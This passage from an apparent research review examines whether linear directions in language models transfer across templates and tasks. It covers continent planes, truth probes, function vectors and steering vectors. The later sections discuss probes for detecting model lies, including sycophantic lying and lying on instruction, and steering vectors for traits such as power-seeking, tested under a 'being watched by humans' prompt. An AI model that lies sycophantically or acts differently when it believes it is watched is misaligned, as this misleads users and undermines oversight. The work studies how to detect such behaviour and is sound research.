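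It did so for all 96 questions at all 36 layers. This test is far easier than the continent plane's, so beating the plane's 69.8% at layer 21 is not good evidence of better transfer. The direction comes from the same two countries it is tested on, so it only has to capture a difference between their names that persists across wordings. The centre is also recomputed each time as the midpoint between the two countries' states under the wording being tested, which removes any shift of the threshold.

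With that centre, the two countries in a pair always have equal and opposite coordinates, so either both are classified correctly or both are misclassified. The 96 questions therefore give only 48 separate results. Wei and colleagues say that the score tests transfer between wordings within a pair, not classification of unseen countries. It is still useful as a test of wording alone, because it shows that these paraphrases don't reverse the order of two known countries along a direction fitted on one of the wordings.

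Even where the continent could be read perfectly from the direction, the direction did not always affect the answer. Deleting it or reversing it (changing the sign of the state's coordinate along it) lowered the margin more than the random controls did only at layers 28 to 36. The effects were largest at layer 32, where deletion lowered the margin by 2.4 more than the strongest control did, and reversal by 7.2 more. All 96 answers stayed correct after deletion, while 15 switched to the paired continent after reversal. Replacing the whole state with the other country's state switched all 96.

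The late effect may come partly from the continent itself. The difference between Angola's and Japan's states includes the difference between Africa and Asia. Wei and colleagues removed the part of this continent difference that lies in the fitted plane, but a plane estimated from two countries per continent can miss much of it. Any part it misses stays in the request direction, so deleting that direction would also delete some of the answer.

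A comparison in another task fits this explanation. When a question lists two countries and asks about one of them, the request direction can again come from a single pair or be averaged over three pairs. Across the three pairs, each continent supplies the first country once and the second country once, so the continents largely cancel in the average. In Qwen's last five layers, deleting the single-pair direction had an effect of about 3.1, while deleting the averaged direction did less damage than the strongest random control. Wei and colleagues note that the single-pair deletions were also about five times as long (80.5 against 16.4), and that they can't separate the effect of length from that of direction. Continent content left in the single-pair direction would explain both the larger effect and the greater length.

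### Two countries in one question

Most of the paper uses this two-country task, which Wei and colleagues ran on Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct and Gemma-3-4B-Instruct as well as Qwen. A prompt lists Kenya as the first country and China as the second, then asks, "Which continent is the first country located in?" Changing only "first" to "second" in the question changes the answer from Africa to Asia, so the state at the end of the prompt must reflect which country the question is about.

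They fitted a new continent plane for each model and layer, again with six countries and two questions per continent. They screened the effects on another six countries and checked them on two further groups of six. In all three groups, deleting the plane damaged the answers more than the random controls did at layers 27–36 in Qwen, 14–28 in Llama and 18–34 in Gemma.

The larger test uses 48 countries that are in none of these groups. The single-country experiment used the same 48, so the two tests are not independent evidence about new countries. Each of the 24 pairs appears in both orders, with both requests, and in two wordings that were not used in the fit. This gives 192 questions per model, and the unedited models answered all of them correctly. Wei and colleagues fixed the layers in advance and computed the intervals by resampling whole pairs, which treats the eight versions of a pair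 as related.

| | Qwen | Llama | Gemma |
|---|---|---|---|
| Layers in the model | 36 | 28 | 34 |
| Late layers tested | 32, 34 | 28 | 25, 30 |
| Effect of deleting the continent plane | 6.0 | 8.3 | 13.3 |
| 95% interval | 5.6 to 6.4 | 8.1 to 8.5 | 12.4 to 13.9 |

If the continent names are single tokens, an effect of 6.0 means that deletion reduced the odds of the correct continent over the paired one by a factor of at least 400. The three figures can't be ranked because the models' scores have different scales. But in every model, the answers for 48 new countries depended on something in a plane fitted on six questions.

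To check how much the result depends on the fitting countries, Wei and colleagues also refitted the plane three times, leaving out a different one of the three fitting pairs each time. Two of the continents then had only one country each, so a single state served as the class mean. Deletion still had a positive effect in every fit, with every set of random vectors and in both groups of test countries, at all the layers they compared, so no single pair is responsible for the effect. This check only required a positive effect, though, and two planes can both produce one while pointing in rather different directions. The angles between the original and refitted planes would show how stable the estimate is.

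The mean difference between "first" and "second" requests carried over less reliably. On the 48 new countries, deleting it had an effect of 0.5 in Qwen's layers 29 and 31, 3.3 in Gemma's layer 24 and 0.1 in Llama's layers 15 and 24. At the later layers in the table, deleting it did no more damage than the strongest random control. When Wei and colleagues reran Qwen with higher numerical precision and a different mix of wordings and orders, the interval for the earlier effect included zero. The direction still separated the states for the two requests at the late layers, so a request direction can carry over as a way to tell requests apart even when deleting it no longer affects the answer.

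Wei and colleagues also tested whether a "first against second" direction from a different task affected continent questions. In that task, the prompt states that Kenya has the marker "dax" and China the marker "fep", and the model has to give the marker of one record. The direction had a consistent effect only in Qwen when the answer was an adjective such as "African", where the effect was at most 0.11. This is weak evidence that the direction doesn't transfer, because before the test they removed everything it shared with the continent task's own contrast between "first" and "second". If the two tasks had used the same direction, nothing would have been left to test. The cosine between the two contrasts before this step would be more informative.

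A related experiment on capitals gave a clearer result, but only in one model, the base version of Qwen2.5-3B. Wei and colleagues used regression instead of class means to find the component that represents which of two countries the question asks about. They fitted it on 15 pairs and tested it on 21 others, in two new phrasings. On 81 of 84 questions, exchanging the component at layer 26 moved the answer towards the other capital by more than any control did. The procedure did not meet its criteria in any of the three instruction-tuned models, so successful transfer in a base model does not guarantee it in an instruction-tuned one. Gemma came closest, with a larger shift than any control on 63 of 104 questions.

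### Adjectives and invented codes

In the two-country task, Wei and colleagues could also change the form of the answer without changing the fact. The answer for Kenya can be "Africa", "African" or an invented code. The prompt defines the codes ("dax" for Africa, "wug" for Asia and "blicket" for Europe), but it does not give Kenya's continent, so the model has to recall it.

For this test they added a vector instead of deleting one. They computed the class means from questions with noun answers, then steered with the full-length difference between two means on questions that used a different template. For a question about Kenya paired with China, for example, they added the Asian mean minus the African mean. They applied the vector at layer 34 in Qwen, 28 in Llama and 33 in Gemma, and measured how much further it moved the margin towards the paired answer than the strongest of eight random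 vectors did. To pass, this extra shift had to be positive in both test groups and for at least two of the three country pairs in each.

| | Qwen | Llama | Gemma |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shift when the answer is an adjective | 15.7 | 19.8 | 46.1 |
| Code mappings that passed | 1 of 5 | 0 of 4 | 0 of 2 |

The directions carried over to adjectives in all three models. For codes, Wei and colleagues tried six mappings per model and kept those for which the unedited model always preferred the correct code. The directions carried over in only one of the 11 remaining cases.

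They conclude that nouns and adjectives share a component, which does not work unchanged under every mapping. Editing such late layers made the failure with codes almost inevitable. Layer 28 is Llama's last, so after the edit the model only rescales the state and compares it with its vocabulary vectors. No layer is left to look up the code for Asia in the prompt. Gemma has one layer left and Qwen two. Even if these models stored the continent separately from any word, an edit this late would be unlikely to change "dax" to "wug".

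Success with adjectives is weaker evidence that the state represents a continent in a general sense. The stored vectors for "Africa" and "African" are probably similar, since the words occur in similar contexts. If so, a push that favours "Asia" over "Africa" will also favour "Asian" over "African", even without such a representation.

### A continent or a word

The late plane may therefore represent the word the model is about to produce. This would make the perfect score at layer 33 less impressive, because templates A, B and C all require the same word. The model's states just before it produces "Africa" must have something in common, whatever the question was.

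Experiments on other tasks support this reading for the last layers. *Locating and Extracting Relational Concepts in Large Language Models* (2024) applies the model's output step early, to last-position states of a 7-billion-parameter Mistral model during factual questions. At layers 7 and 16, some of the top words described the relation in the question. At layer 27, the top word was the correct answer.

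Haim and McNamee (2026), in *Depth-Wise Emergence of Prediction-Centric Geometry in Large Language Models*, found a similar pattern for mean differences. They gave three models of 7 to 8 billion parameters 144 prompts of the form "Two months from March is", averaged the last-position states by the month the model predicted, and added the differences between these averages at the same position. These vectors changed the prediction mainly in the last third of the layers. Differences between starting months, added at the month's own position, worked mainly in the first two thirds. Deleting Qwen's continent plane matters from layer 27 of 36, which fits the result for predicted months. But averaging by predicted month can't distinguish a month from its name, so the result shows in which layers such directions work but not what they represent.

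Multiple-choice questions separate an answer from the symbol that expresses it. Wong, Nouwen and Gatt (2026), in *When Models Decide and When They Bind*, trained probes on Qwen3-8B and on Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, which is also used in the continent experiments. They then reassigned the options' letters without reordering the options. Just after the last option, in the middle layers, the probes still identified the position of the winning option but not its new letter. Close to the answer, in the late layers, they identified the letter but no longer the position. If continent codes work in the same way, a late state at the end of a code question will mainly represent "dax", so a vector that distinguishes Africa from Asia will have little effect there.

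In *Answer, Assemble, Ace* (2024), replacing Olmo 7B Instruct's hidden state at layer 24 determined which answer choice the model gave on a task about colours, and later layers mostly carried the choice forward. The paper suggests that information in a hidden state takes a couple of layers to raise the scores of the corresponding words. An edit in the last one or two layers leaves hardly enough of them for this, let alone for looking up a code as well.

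The earlier layers may still contain more than words. *Separating Tongue from Thought* (2024) replaces a state in one translation prompt with the state from another prompt that has a different concept and output language. Before layer 12, this edit changed neither the concept nor the language of the output. At about layers 12 to 16, the model gave the original concept in the new language, and after that it gave the new concept in the new language. The state therefore carries the output language before the concept, and at the intermediate layers it does not yet determine a particular word. From layer 16 on, the edit changes both concept and language, which would also happen if the state represented the finished word.

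*Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* gives more direct evidence, from Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5, that a model can represent concepts that aren't in the text. For each word in the vocabulary, its method finds the direction that on average makes the model more likely to output that word at some later point. In the middle layers, the words that score highest along these directions often name concepts that appear in neither the prompt nor the next word. In the final few layers, the highest-scoring words switch to the word the model is about to output. A continent direction fitted in the middle layers could therefore represent something more general than one fitted near the end, even with the same templates and countries.

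The continent experiments give some evidence that the plane represents more than the output word. In Llama and Gemma, deleting the plane damages answers from about halfway through the model, well before the final layers. The effect also starts no later for codes than for nouns, at layer 27 for both in Qwen and layer 14 for both in Llama. Producing a code takes an extra step after the model identifies the continent, so a plane that represented only the output word should start to matter later for codes. The evidence is limited because Wei and colleagues fitted a separate plane for each format and used only one mapping between continents and codes, so the two always change together.

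Averaging over mappings would separate the continent from the code word. The codes "dax", "wug" and "blicket" can be assigned to the three continents in six ways. If the African, Asian and European class means each include equally many questions from all six mappings, every code contributes equally to each mean. Under the additive model, the codes then cancel in the differences, and only the continent remains. Adding such a difference in the middle layers, perhaps around layer 16 in Llama, would leave the model enough layers to look up the new code. If the answer then changed from "dax" to "wug" under one mapping and from "dax" to "blicket" under another, the direction would represent the continent and not the word.

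## True and false statements under different instructions

Researchers have tested transfer more thoroughly for truth than for any other category, partly because truth has only two values, so a single mean difference covers it, and because it is easy to generate thousands of statements with undisputed labels. A direction that separates true statements from false ones could also help detect when a model outputs something that its hidden states represent as false, but only if the direction works on statements unlike those used to fit it.

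Using true and false statements also avoids a weakness of the continent experiments, where the peculiarities of each country's name stay in the class mean, because the same city can appear in both a true and a false statement. Marks and Tegmark wrote one of each for about 750 large cities, using the template "The city of [city] is in [country]." They drew the false countries in proportion to how often each country appeared in the true statements, so a statement ending in "China" was no more likely to be true than any other. If a hidden state is the sum of a part for the city, a part for the country and a part for their combination, the city parts cancel in the mean difference and the country parts nearly cancel. The rest depends on whether the city is in that country. The wording remains a concern, because every statement follows the same template.

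### Transfer between topics

Marks and Tegmark fitted plain mean differences, logistic regression and an unsupervised method on one set of statements and tested them on others. They centred the data and used probes without a constant term, which amounts to recentring if each set is centred on its own mean. In the 13- and 70-billion-parameter LLaMA-2 models, all three methods correctly classified more than 95% of statements about Spanish words after being fitted on comparisons such as "Sixty-one is larger than seventy-four" and their "smaller than" counterparts. In the 7-billion-parameter model, the mean difference did worse than the other two methods.

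The truth directions reflect more than how probable the text is. "Paris is in France" is more probable than "Paris is in Egypt", but negation reverses this relation between truth and probability, because "France" remains the most probable country after "The city of Paris is not in". In the largest model, the correlation between truth and log-probability was 0.85 for the city statements and −0.63 for their negations. Directions fitted on probable and improbable text without factual content did worse than chance on some of the sets where the correlation was negative.

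The steering results are harder to interpret. In the 13-billion-parameter model, the mean difference between probable and improbable text scored 0.70 for making the model treat false Spanish statements as true (1 is a complete change), while the direction from city statements scored 0.77. Truth and probability correlated at 0.95 in the Spanish statements, so success on them is weak evidence that a direction represents truth. Adding negated city statements to the city data raised the score from 0.77 to 0.85. Adding "smaller than" statements to "larger than" ones lowered it from 0.71 to 0.26, even though the combined direction classified the Spanish statements more accurately.

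### The word "not"

Early truth classifiers, trained only on affirmative statements, failed on sentences containing "not". Bürger, Hamprecht and Nadler (2024), in *Truth is Universal*, explained this failure with two directions. They collected statements on six topics, including cities, chemical symbols and animal classes, and negated each one. For LLaMA-3-8B-Instruct, they recorded the hidden state at the last token of each statement at layer 12. They approximated the state for statement j in set i as

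h_ij ≈ μ_i + τ t_G + τ p t_P.

Here μ_i is the set's average state, τ is +1 for true statements and −1 for false ones, and p is +1 for affirmative sets and −1 for negated ones. The general direction t_G points from false to true in both kinds of set. The polarity-sensitive direction t_P points from false to true in affirmative sets and from true to false in negated ones.

The mean difference is therefore 2(t_G + t_P) for affirmative statements and 2(t_G − t_P) for negated ones. If t_G and t_P are perpendicular, the cosine between these two mean differences is

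(‖t_G‖² − ‖t_P‖²) / (‖t_G‖² + ‖t_P‖²).

The affirmative direction ranks negated statements correctly when t_G is longer than t_P, doesn't separate them when the two have equal length, and ranks them in the wrong order when t_P is longer. In the additive model, t_P is an interaction between category and wording, so recentring can't correct either failure.

Marks and Tegmark had already found that, in LLaMA-2-13B, the directions for city statements and their negations were opposite in early layers, then perpendicular, and finally aligned. They suggested that the early layers represent something like a close association between the city and the country, which is present in true affirmative statements and false negated ones.

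Fitting on both affirmative and negated statements fixes this. If there are equal numbers of each, and equal numbers of true and false statements within each set, t_P cancels out of the pooled mean difference, and the least-squares estimate of t_G is exactly half that difference. Bürger and colleagues fitted the two directions on five topics and tested them on the sixth. True and false statements separated almost perfectly along t_G, with or without "not". Along t_P, the AUROC was close to 1 for affirmative statements and close to 0 for negated ones. The general direction, t_G, also carried over to German translations and to sentences joined by "and" or "or".

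The threshold still depends somewhat on polarity. Bürger and colleagues therefore built a classifier that uses the coordinate along t_G and a second coordinate that distinguishes affirmative from negated statements. They compared it with logistic regression and a plain mean difference with one fitted threshold. The table gives each method's accuracy in per cent on new topics and on 104 model replies from role-playing scenarios, some of which included a reason to lie.

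| Method | New topics | Role-play replies |
|---|---|---|
| t_G with polarity coordinate | 93.9 | 93.8 |
| Mean difference | 92.2 | 90.5 |
| Logistic regression | 94.6 | 79 |

Since t_G and the pooled mean difference have the same direction in a balanced fit, the gap of two to three points between the first two rows probably comes from the threshold. Logistic regression was slightly better on statements that resembled the fitting data but much worse on the role-play replies, where its accuracy also varied widely across training samples.

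Two directions don't capture all the linear information about truth. After Bürger and colleagues removed both, a new direction could still separate true from false statements about cities, but it failed on other topics. So a direction fitted on one topic can mix general and topic-specific parts, even when the statements used to fit it are balanced for negation.

### Nine tasks at every layer

Bürger and colleagues studied one layer of each model. Poulis, Crovella and Terzi (2026), in *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs*, fitted directions at every layer of four instruction-tuned models (Llama-3.2-3B, Llama-3.1-8B, Gemma-2-2B and Gemma-2-9B). They used six factual tasks (F0–F5) and three arithmetic tasks (A1–A3), with 1,000 to 2,000 statements each. The last column gives the share of variance in Llama-3.1-8B's states at layer 25 of 32 that lies along the fitted truth direction.

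| Task | Example or description | Variance along truth direction |
|---|---|---|
| F0 | "The city of Paris is in France." | 17.0% |
| F1 | "The city of Paris is not in Australia." | 13.6% |
| F2 | Two city statements joined by "and" | 29.3% |
| F3 | "Exactly 2 of the following cities are in France: Paris, Marseille." | 3.3% |
| F4 | The same kind of count over five cities | 1.1% |
| F5 | Two counts over six cities | 1.1% |
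| A1 | 37 + 15 = 52 | 1.0% |
| A2 | (37 + 15) − 4 = 48 | 0.7% |
| A3 | (37 + 15)/(12 − 8) = 13 | 0.5% |

All the directions are the weights of logistic probes, not mean differences. Poulis and colleagues centred the states on the mean of the training set and fitted no constant term. They did not recentre for each new condition, but they scored the probes by AUROC, which a constant shift can't change. The failures below therefore can't be due to the threshold alone.

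For F0–F3, probes reached nearly perfect scores on their own task in the early to middle layers. The arithmetic and longer counting tasks needed much later layers. A high score on a probe's own task did not reliably predict transfer. From layer 4, the F0 probe classified city statements almost perfectly, but at layers 4–10 its AUROC on their negations was close to 0. In the middle layers, F0 probes worked on both.

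The lengths of t_G and t_P explain this change. At layer 7, t_P accounted for 38% of the truth-related variance and t_G for about 10%. If these shares are proportional to squared lengths, the cosine formula gives −0.58 within the plane of the two directions, so the order of negated statements should reverse. At layer 12, which Bürger and colleagues used, both shares were about 33%, and the formula gives 0. By layer 16, t_G had the larger share. The balance that *Truth is Universal* found between the two directions at layer 12 is therefore part of a transition between layers.

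### Asking the model to judge

Poulis and colleagues also varied what came before and after each statement. In the basic condition, the model received only the statement. The other templates began with a request to judge it and ended with "Answer:". Three requests applied to any factual statement:

- "Is the following correct?"
- "Is the following statement TRUE or FALSE?"
- "Are you able to evaluate the following statement according to its truthfulness?"

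A fourth asked about the correctness of an arithmetic expression.

On F0–F2, directions fitted without a request were almost orthogonal (cosine near 0) to those fitted with "Is the following correct?" For the other tasks, the cosine was also low in the early and middle layers but higher in the last ones. Directions fitted under different requests were highly aligned with each other, even though one request calls for "True" or "False" and another for "Yes" or "No". Peculiarities of the statements can't fully explain this agreement, because the directions fitted without a request came from the same statements and did not align with the others.

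Accuracy fell less uniformly than one would expect from the low cosines. Poulis and colleagues fitted directions on prompts without a request, then applied them to states under "Is the following correct?". The AUROC for F0 and F1 dropped sharply at particular layers, while F3–F5 showed a large gap throughout. The arithmetic directions lost less, and their largest drop was for A1 at layer 12, where the probe reached only about 0.65 even under its own template.

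An ordinary cosine near 0 can also exaggerate how much a probe has changed. Ying, Ravfogel and colleagues (2026), in *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis*, measured this effect in Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct, where their data effectively occupied fewer than 100 of 8,192 dimensions. Across pairs of datasets, the ordinary cosine between two probes explained 56% of the variation in transfer AUROC, while the cosine weighted by the test data's covariance explained 98%. Poulis and colleagues used the ordinary cosine, so the near-orthogonality they found may partly reflect dimensions that don't affect the ranking of statements. Mean differences might also align better than the trained weights, but Poulis and colleagues did not compare them.

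In their control experiments, the request alone did not rotate the direction. When they kept "Is the following correct?" but removed "Answer:", the direction stayed closely aligned with the one fitted on the statement alone. Replacing the colon after "Answer" with a full stop made little difference. The hidden state after "Answer" therefore differs from the state at the end of the statement, probably because the model is about to reply.

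Both the position of the recorded state and the model's task seem to matter. In another control, the irrelevant sentence "Green table running bright." came before the statement and "Answer:" came after it. This also turned the direction at most layers, but less than a request to judge the statement did. The same was true of "Read the following sentence."

These results suggest a distinction between rewording a task and changing it. "Is the following correct?" and "Is the following statement TRUE or FALSE?" call for the same judgement, and the state comes from the same point in the reply. With a bare statement, there is no question to answer, and the final state comes before any reply begins. The three continent questions are rewordings of one task, so the good transfer between them is weak evidence that the direction would work in a plain sentence about Kenya.

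A request to judge also made directions transfer better across tasks. At layer 25 of Llama-3.1-8B, directions fitted on A1 had an average AUROC on F0–F2 of 0.96 without a request and 1.00 with one. Directions fitted on A2 transferred weakly without a request but reached 0.96 with one. The two control sentences did not produce this improvement. The arithmetic request helped less than the more general ones. In the Gemma models, the gain appeared mainly for directions fitted on counting tasks.

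Requests did not improve transfer to the harder tasks. A direction fitted on F3 scored only 0.57 on F4, while F4's own direction scored 0.82. Scores dropped once the list had three cities, which suggests that the two-city version lets the model check each city without counting. Harder statements are also longer, so length may explain part of the difference. Poulis and colleagues did not measure the models' own answers, and they do not report keeping all of a city's statements together in either the training or the test data. The tests therefore compare tasks and instructions but provide little evidence about new cities.

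### Five wordings of a causal question

Transfer can also fail between templates that ask for the same judgement. *Causal Tongue-Tie* (Ding and Zhang, 2026) used 80 short stories from the CLADDER benchmark whose evidence contradicts common sense, for example by stating that smoking prevents lung cancer. Each story has two prompts with opposite correct answers, one asking whether the first event causes the second and one asking the reverse. The category is therefore the causal direction the story supports, which is related to real-world truth but not the same.

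Ding and Zhang wrote five versions of the question: the original, a shorter one, one in the passive voice, a Chinese translation and an indirect phrasing. For each version, they trained a logistic probe on the last-token states of Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct at layer 16 of 28. On stories left out of training, the probes were 96–100% accurate when tested with the same wording they were trained on. The model's Yes/No answers were 53–71% accurate.

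They then applied each probe to the other wordings without retraining it. The table's rows show the wording used to fit the probe, and its columns show the wording used to test it.

| | Original | Short | Passive | Chinese | Indirect |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 1.000 | 0.956 | 0.838 | 0.688 | 0.781 |
| Short | 0.838 | 1.000 | 0.500 | 0.713 | 0.719 |
| Passive | 0.500 | 0.631 | 1.000 | 0.500 | 0.938 |
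| Chinese | 0.550 | 0.806 | 0.562 | 1.000 | 0.569 |
| Indirect | 0.500 | 0.656 | 0.750 | 0.450 | 1.000 |

The diagonal entries are perfect because each probe is tested on the data it was fitted to. The other 20 entries average 0.672. The same 80 stories appear under every wording, so new stories can't explain the drop. Ding and Zhang conclude that the fitted direction depends on the template and that none of their probes works for all five templates.

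But the table reports accuracy, and Ding and Zhang describe no recentring, so some of the failures may come from a shifted threshold. Four entries are exactly 0.500, which is the accuracy of a probe that gives every prompt the same label, since each story has two opposite answers. The scores are also asymmetric, with the original probe 83.8% accurate on the passive wording and the passive probe 50% accurate on the original. A rotation alone would usually reduce transfer both ways, although differences in spread could also make it asymmetric. AUROC scores, or accuracies after recentring, would show how often the direction itself failed.

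The choice of layer may matter just as much. In a separate test, Ding and Zhang fitted a probe on CLADDER and applied it to two sets of questions from another causal benchmark. The accuracies were 0.506 and 0.606 at layer 16, but 0.844 and 0.913 at layer 24. The layer 24 figures are somewhat optimistic because that layer was the best of those tried. The template comparison, which also found poor transfer, used only layer 16, so later layers might give a better result.

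Ding and Zhang also acknowledge that the labels are partly confounded with the form of the question, because the two prompts for each story swap its two events. A probe can then learn word-order cues that work under one template and fail under another. Mean-difference directions could pick up the same cues, but the study has no transfer table for these directions.

### Training on varied data

A direction fitted on one kind of statement may include features specific to that kind. If so, fitting on several kinds should help, as it did for negation. Cho, Wu and colleagues (2026) tested this in *The Confidence Manifold* with 11 models, using correct and incorrect answers to questions from five datasets. Within TruthfulQA, plain mean differences reached an AUROC of 0.72–0.91 and trained probes 0.80–0.97. Probes fitted on a single dataset scored 0.39–0.66 on the others. Scores below 0.5 mean that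 some directions ranked incorrect answers above correct ones more often than not, which a threshold shift can't cause. Training on several datasets raised the scores to 0.73–0.91 in instruction-tuned models with at least one billion parameters.

Probes trained on a single dataset do sometimes transfer. *Truth is Universal* found good transfer to new topics, and *Probing the Geometry of Truth* (2025) reports that probes trained only on simple statements also worked well on logical transformations of those statements and on short question-answering tasks. Ying and colleagues tried to reconcile such results by testing definitions, empirical facts, logic, fiction and ethics, as well as several kinds of deception. They compared mean differences, LDA and logistic regression, and chose logistic regression for the main experiments. Probes fitted on any of the five types of truth generalised to the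 other four but scored only about 0.55 on two kinds of lying.

One is sycophantic lying, where the model abandons its original answer to agree with a user who claims expertise. In the other, the prompt says, "Pretend you're a dishonest person making statements about the world." Ying and colleagues count a true statement as the lie here because it violates the user's expectation, which reverses the relation between the label and factual truth. A direction that tracked only factual truth should therefore rank the examples in reverse, and a probe fitted on this set did score 0.28 on the ordinary statements. The category changed along with the instruction, and this explains part of the failure.

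A probe trained on all the domains together performed about as well on each as that domain's own probe. Ying and colleagues conclude that the model has general truth directions that single-domain training fails to find. But a jointly trained probe can succeed without a shared direction. Suppose each of five domains has its own truth direction, perpendicular to the other four, and statements in a domain vary only along that domain's direction. The sum of the five directions, scaled to length one, keeps 1/√5, or about 45%, of the separation in each domain. If true and false statements were ten standard deviations apart along each domain's own direction, the combined direction would still have an AUROC above 0.999 in all five domains, but it would not separate true from false statements in a sixth domain with its own perpendicular direction.

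This explanation is unlikely for the five types of truth, because single-type probes already transferred, but it is more plausible for the two kinds of lying. When Ying and colleagues removed the general directions and fitted new ones on single domains, each new direction worked well on its own domain but performed close to chance on the others. So there are domain-specific directions that a joint probe could combine.

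One can separate the two explanations by leaving a condition out of the fit, as Bürger and colleagues did with topics. For wordings, one could fit a pooled mean difference on four of Ding and Zhang's templates and test it on the fifth, with new stories and recentring. If this worked whichever template was left out, the templates would share a direction, even though most probes fitted to a single template transfer badly.

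A direction that separates true from false statements in many domains may still work poorly for steering. Ying and colleagues found that steering along domain-specific directions increased the model's confidence in correct answers relative to incorrect ones, while steering along the general direction slightly reduced it. Both kinds of direction came from trained probes. Marks and Tegmark found that mean differences usually steered better than such probes, so a mean difference pooled over all the domains might steer better than the general probe direction.

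## Word tasks and steering vectors across templates

Researchers extract a steering vector from one kind of prompt but usually want it to work in others. Word tasks offer a broad test of whether it does. A function vector is a mean difference that, when added to the hidden state, makes a model perform a task such as giving a word's antonym or plural. *Steerable but Not Decodable* (April 2026 version) extracts such vectors from eight templates per task and tests each one in the other seven.

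### How a function vector works

To get the vector for antonyms under the template "The opposite of X is", the experiment takes 15 words and puts each into two prompts. One prompt contains only the template and the word. The other first gives five solved examples in the same template. The function vector at a given layer is the average difference between the two hidden states:

v = (1/15) Σ [ h(examples and word) − h(word alone) ].

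As with other paired data, subtracting the hidden states of prompts without solved examples from those of prompts with them cancels whatever the prompts share, so the vector v represents what the examples add. Adding αv, where α sets the strength, to the hidden state of a new prompt without examples should have the same effect as including them.

The 12 tasks include antonyms, synonyms, capitals of countries, English-to-Spanish translation, typical colours of objects, past tenses, plurals and first letters. The six models are the base and instruction-tuned versions of Llama-3.1-8B, Gemma-2-9B and Mistral-7B. Each task has two templates in each of four styles: ordinary sentences, symbolic expressions such as "antonym(X) =", questions, and formal phrases such as "Antonym relation: X maps to". The eight templates give 8 × 7 = 56 directed pairs per task, or 4,032 across all tasks and models.

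A task qualifies only if the model's average accuracy reaches 0.10 with each template's own vector, at the best layer and strength. In the base version of Llama, three tasks fail: naming the category a thing belongs to, spelling a word backwards, and reversing the sentiment of a phrase. Across all six models, 62 of the 72 task-model combinations qualify.

### Accuracy within and across templates

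The table gives the results for base Llama. The last column, which is not in the paper, shows how much of the vector's gain over the unsteered model remains when the template changes.

| Task | No vector | Same template | Other templates | Gain kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Antonym | 0.46 | 0.738 | 0.744 | 102% |
| Synonym | 0.20 | 0.357 | 0.316 | 74% |
| Capital of a country | 0.08 | 0.665 | 0.632 | 94% |
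| English to Spanish | 0.56 | 0.833 | 0.656 | 35% |
| Colour of an object | 0.03 | 0.357 | 0.365 | 102% |
| Past tense | 0.50 | 0.892 | 0.793 | 75% |
| Plural | 0.45 | 0.845 | 0.887 | 111% |
| Capital letters | 0.07 | 0.413 | 0.348 | 81% |
| First letter | 0.17 | 0.357 | 0.340 | 91% |

For six of the nine tasks, the two accuracies differ by less than 0.05. The average drop in accuracy is 0.043 in this model and between 0.019 and 0.058 across all six models. Easy templates can't explain the small gaps, because every template is the target equally often in both columns.

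English to Spanish is the clear exception, and transfer looks worse once the baseline is subtracted. The model already translates 56% of the words without any vector. A vector from the same template adds about 27 percentage points, while one from another template adds about 10, so nearly two thirds of the effect is lost. These figures are approximate because the baselines come from separate runs, but they show that raw accuracy is a poor measure of transfer for tasks the model can already partly do.

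The template's style made no detectable difference to how well the vectors transferred. They did about as well when moved from an ordinary sentence to a symbolic expression as when moved between two ordinary sentences. In all six models, the averages within and across styles differed by at most about 0.03.

### Weak vectors and failed tasks

Some templates produce much better vectors than others. In base Llama, "Given the word X, the antonym is" has an accuracy of 0.92 with its own vector, but "X has the opposite meaning of" has only 0.10. For capital letters, "The uppercase version of X is" has an accuracy of 0.90 and "X in uppercase is" has 0.00. Over all pairs, a vector's accuracy on its own template correlates with its accuracy on other templates at 0.80 to 0.93, depending on the model. *Steerable but Not Decodable* concludes that failures across templates come mainly from weak source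 vectors, not from incompatible templates.

The correlation alone doesn't establish this. There is one figure per model, which apparently pools all the tasks, and some tasks are easier than others. If every vector for plurals scored 0.9 everywhere and every vector for synonyms scored 0.3 everywhere, the correlation would be perfect even though no template was a better source than any other. This effect is probably large, because the task a pair belongs to explains 40–59% of the variation in transfer accuracy. A correlation within each task would be better evidence.

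A vector's accuracy on its own template also depends on how well the model completes that template. "X has the opposite meaning of" may score poorly even with a good vector, because the model continues this phrase badly. To separate the effect of the vector from that of the target template, one could split the 64 accuracies for a task (eight sources by eight targets) into a source part, a target part and an interaction, as the additive model does with hidden states. Only the interaction measures whether two templates are incompatible.

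The gate excludes tasks whose vectors score too low on their own templates. A vector for spelling words backwards that scores 0.03 on its own template will also score close to zero on the others. Counting these pairs as failed transfers would make the templates look incompatible, while averaging their tiny losses into the gap would make transfer look better than it is. Excluding them is reasonable, but the conclusion then covers only tasks for which the method works. The gate is also lenient because it uses an average over templates, so the capital-letter task passes even though one of its templates scores zero.

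### Vectors for behaviours

Evidence from steering vectors for behaviours is less encouraging. These experiments typically use contrastive activation addition, which starts with multiple-choice questions about a trait, such as a desire for power. Researchers append to each question either the letter of the answer that shows the trait or the letter of the one that does not, record the hidden state at that letter, and take the mean difference between the two cases. They then measure how much adding this vector raises the score of the wanted letter relative to the other.

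Tan, Chanin and colleagues (2024) ran an early test of transfer between prompts in *Analysing the Generalisation and Reliability of Steering Vectors*. They used 40 datasets and two models that are now old, Llama-2-7B-Chat and Qwen-1.5-14B-Chat. They extracted vectors under a standard prompt and applied them after inserting an instruction such as "You believe you are being watched by humans." They also tried prompts in which the system message and the user's instruction opposed each other. Across datasets, the effects under the standard and changed prompts had a rank correlation of 0.891 in Llama and 0.694 in Qwen.

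These correlations show that the behaviours that were easy to steer stayed easy to steer, but not that the vectors kept their strength. The correlation would still be 1 if the effect halved on every dataset. Tan and colleagues found weaker effects on average under the new prompts, especially in Qwen. The new prompts also include instructions to show more or less of the behaviour itself, so this is a harder test than a paraphrase.

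The averages hide large differences between questions. On several datasets, the vector pushed the model away from the wanted answer for almost half of the questions. The answer format was part of the reason. Tan and colleagues had balanced the letters A and B in the fitting data, which should have kept the letter out of the mean difference, but the vectors still worked better when the wanted answer had one particular letter. Balancing the data doesn't make the later layers respond equally to a push towards A and a push towards B.

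Braun, Eickhoff and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding (Un)Reliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models*, compared seven types of prompt for extracting the vector, using Llama-2-7B-Chat and 36 datasets of the same kind. The prompts differed in whether the answer was already appended, whether an instruction came first and whether five examples were included. Vectors from all seven types raised the score of the wanted answer on average, and none was clearly the best. Steering lowered that score on about a third of the test questions, ranging from 3% to 50% across datasets. Function vectors could have the same weakness, which the average accuracies in *Steerable but Not Decodable* would not show.

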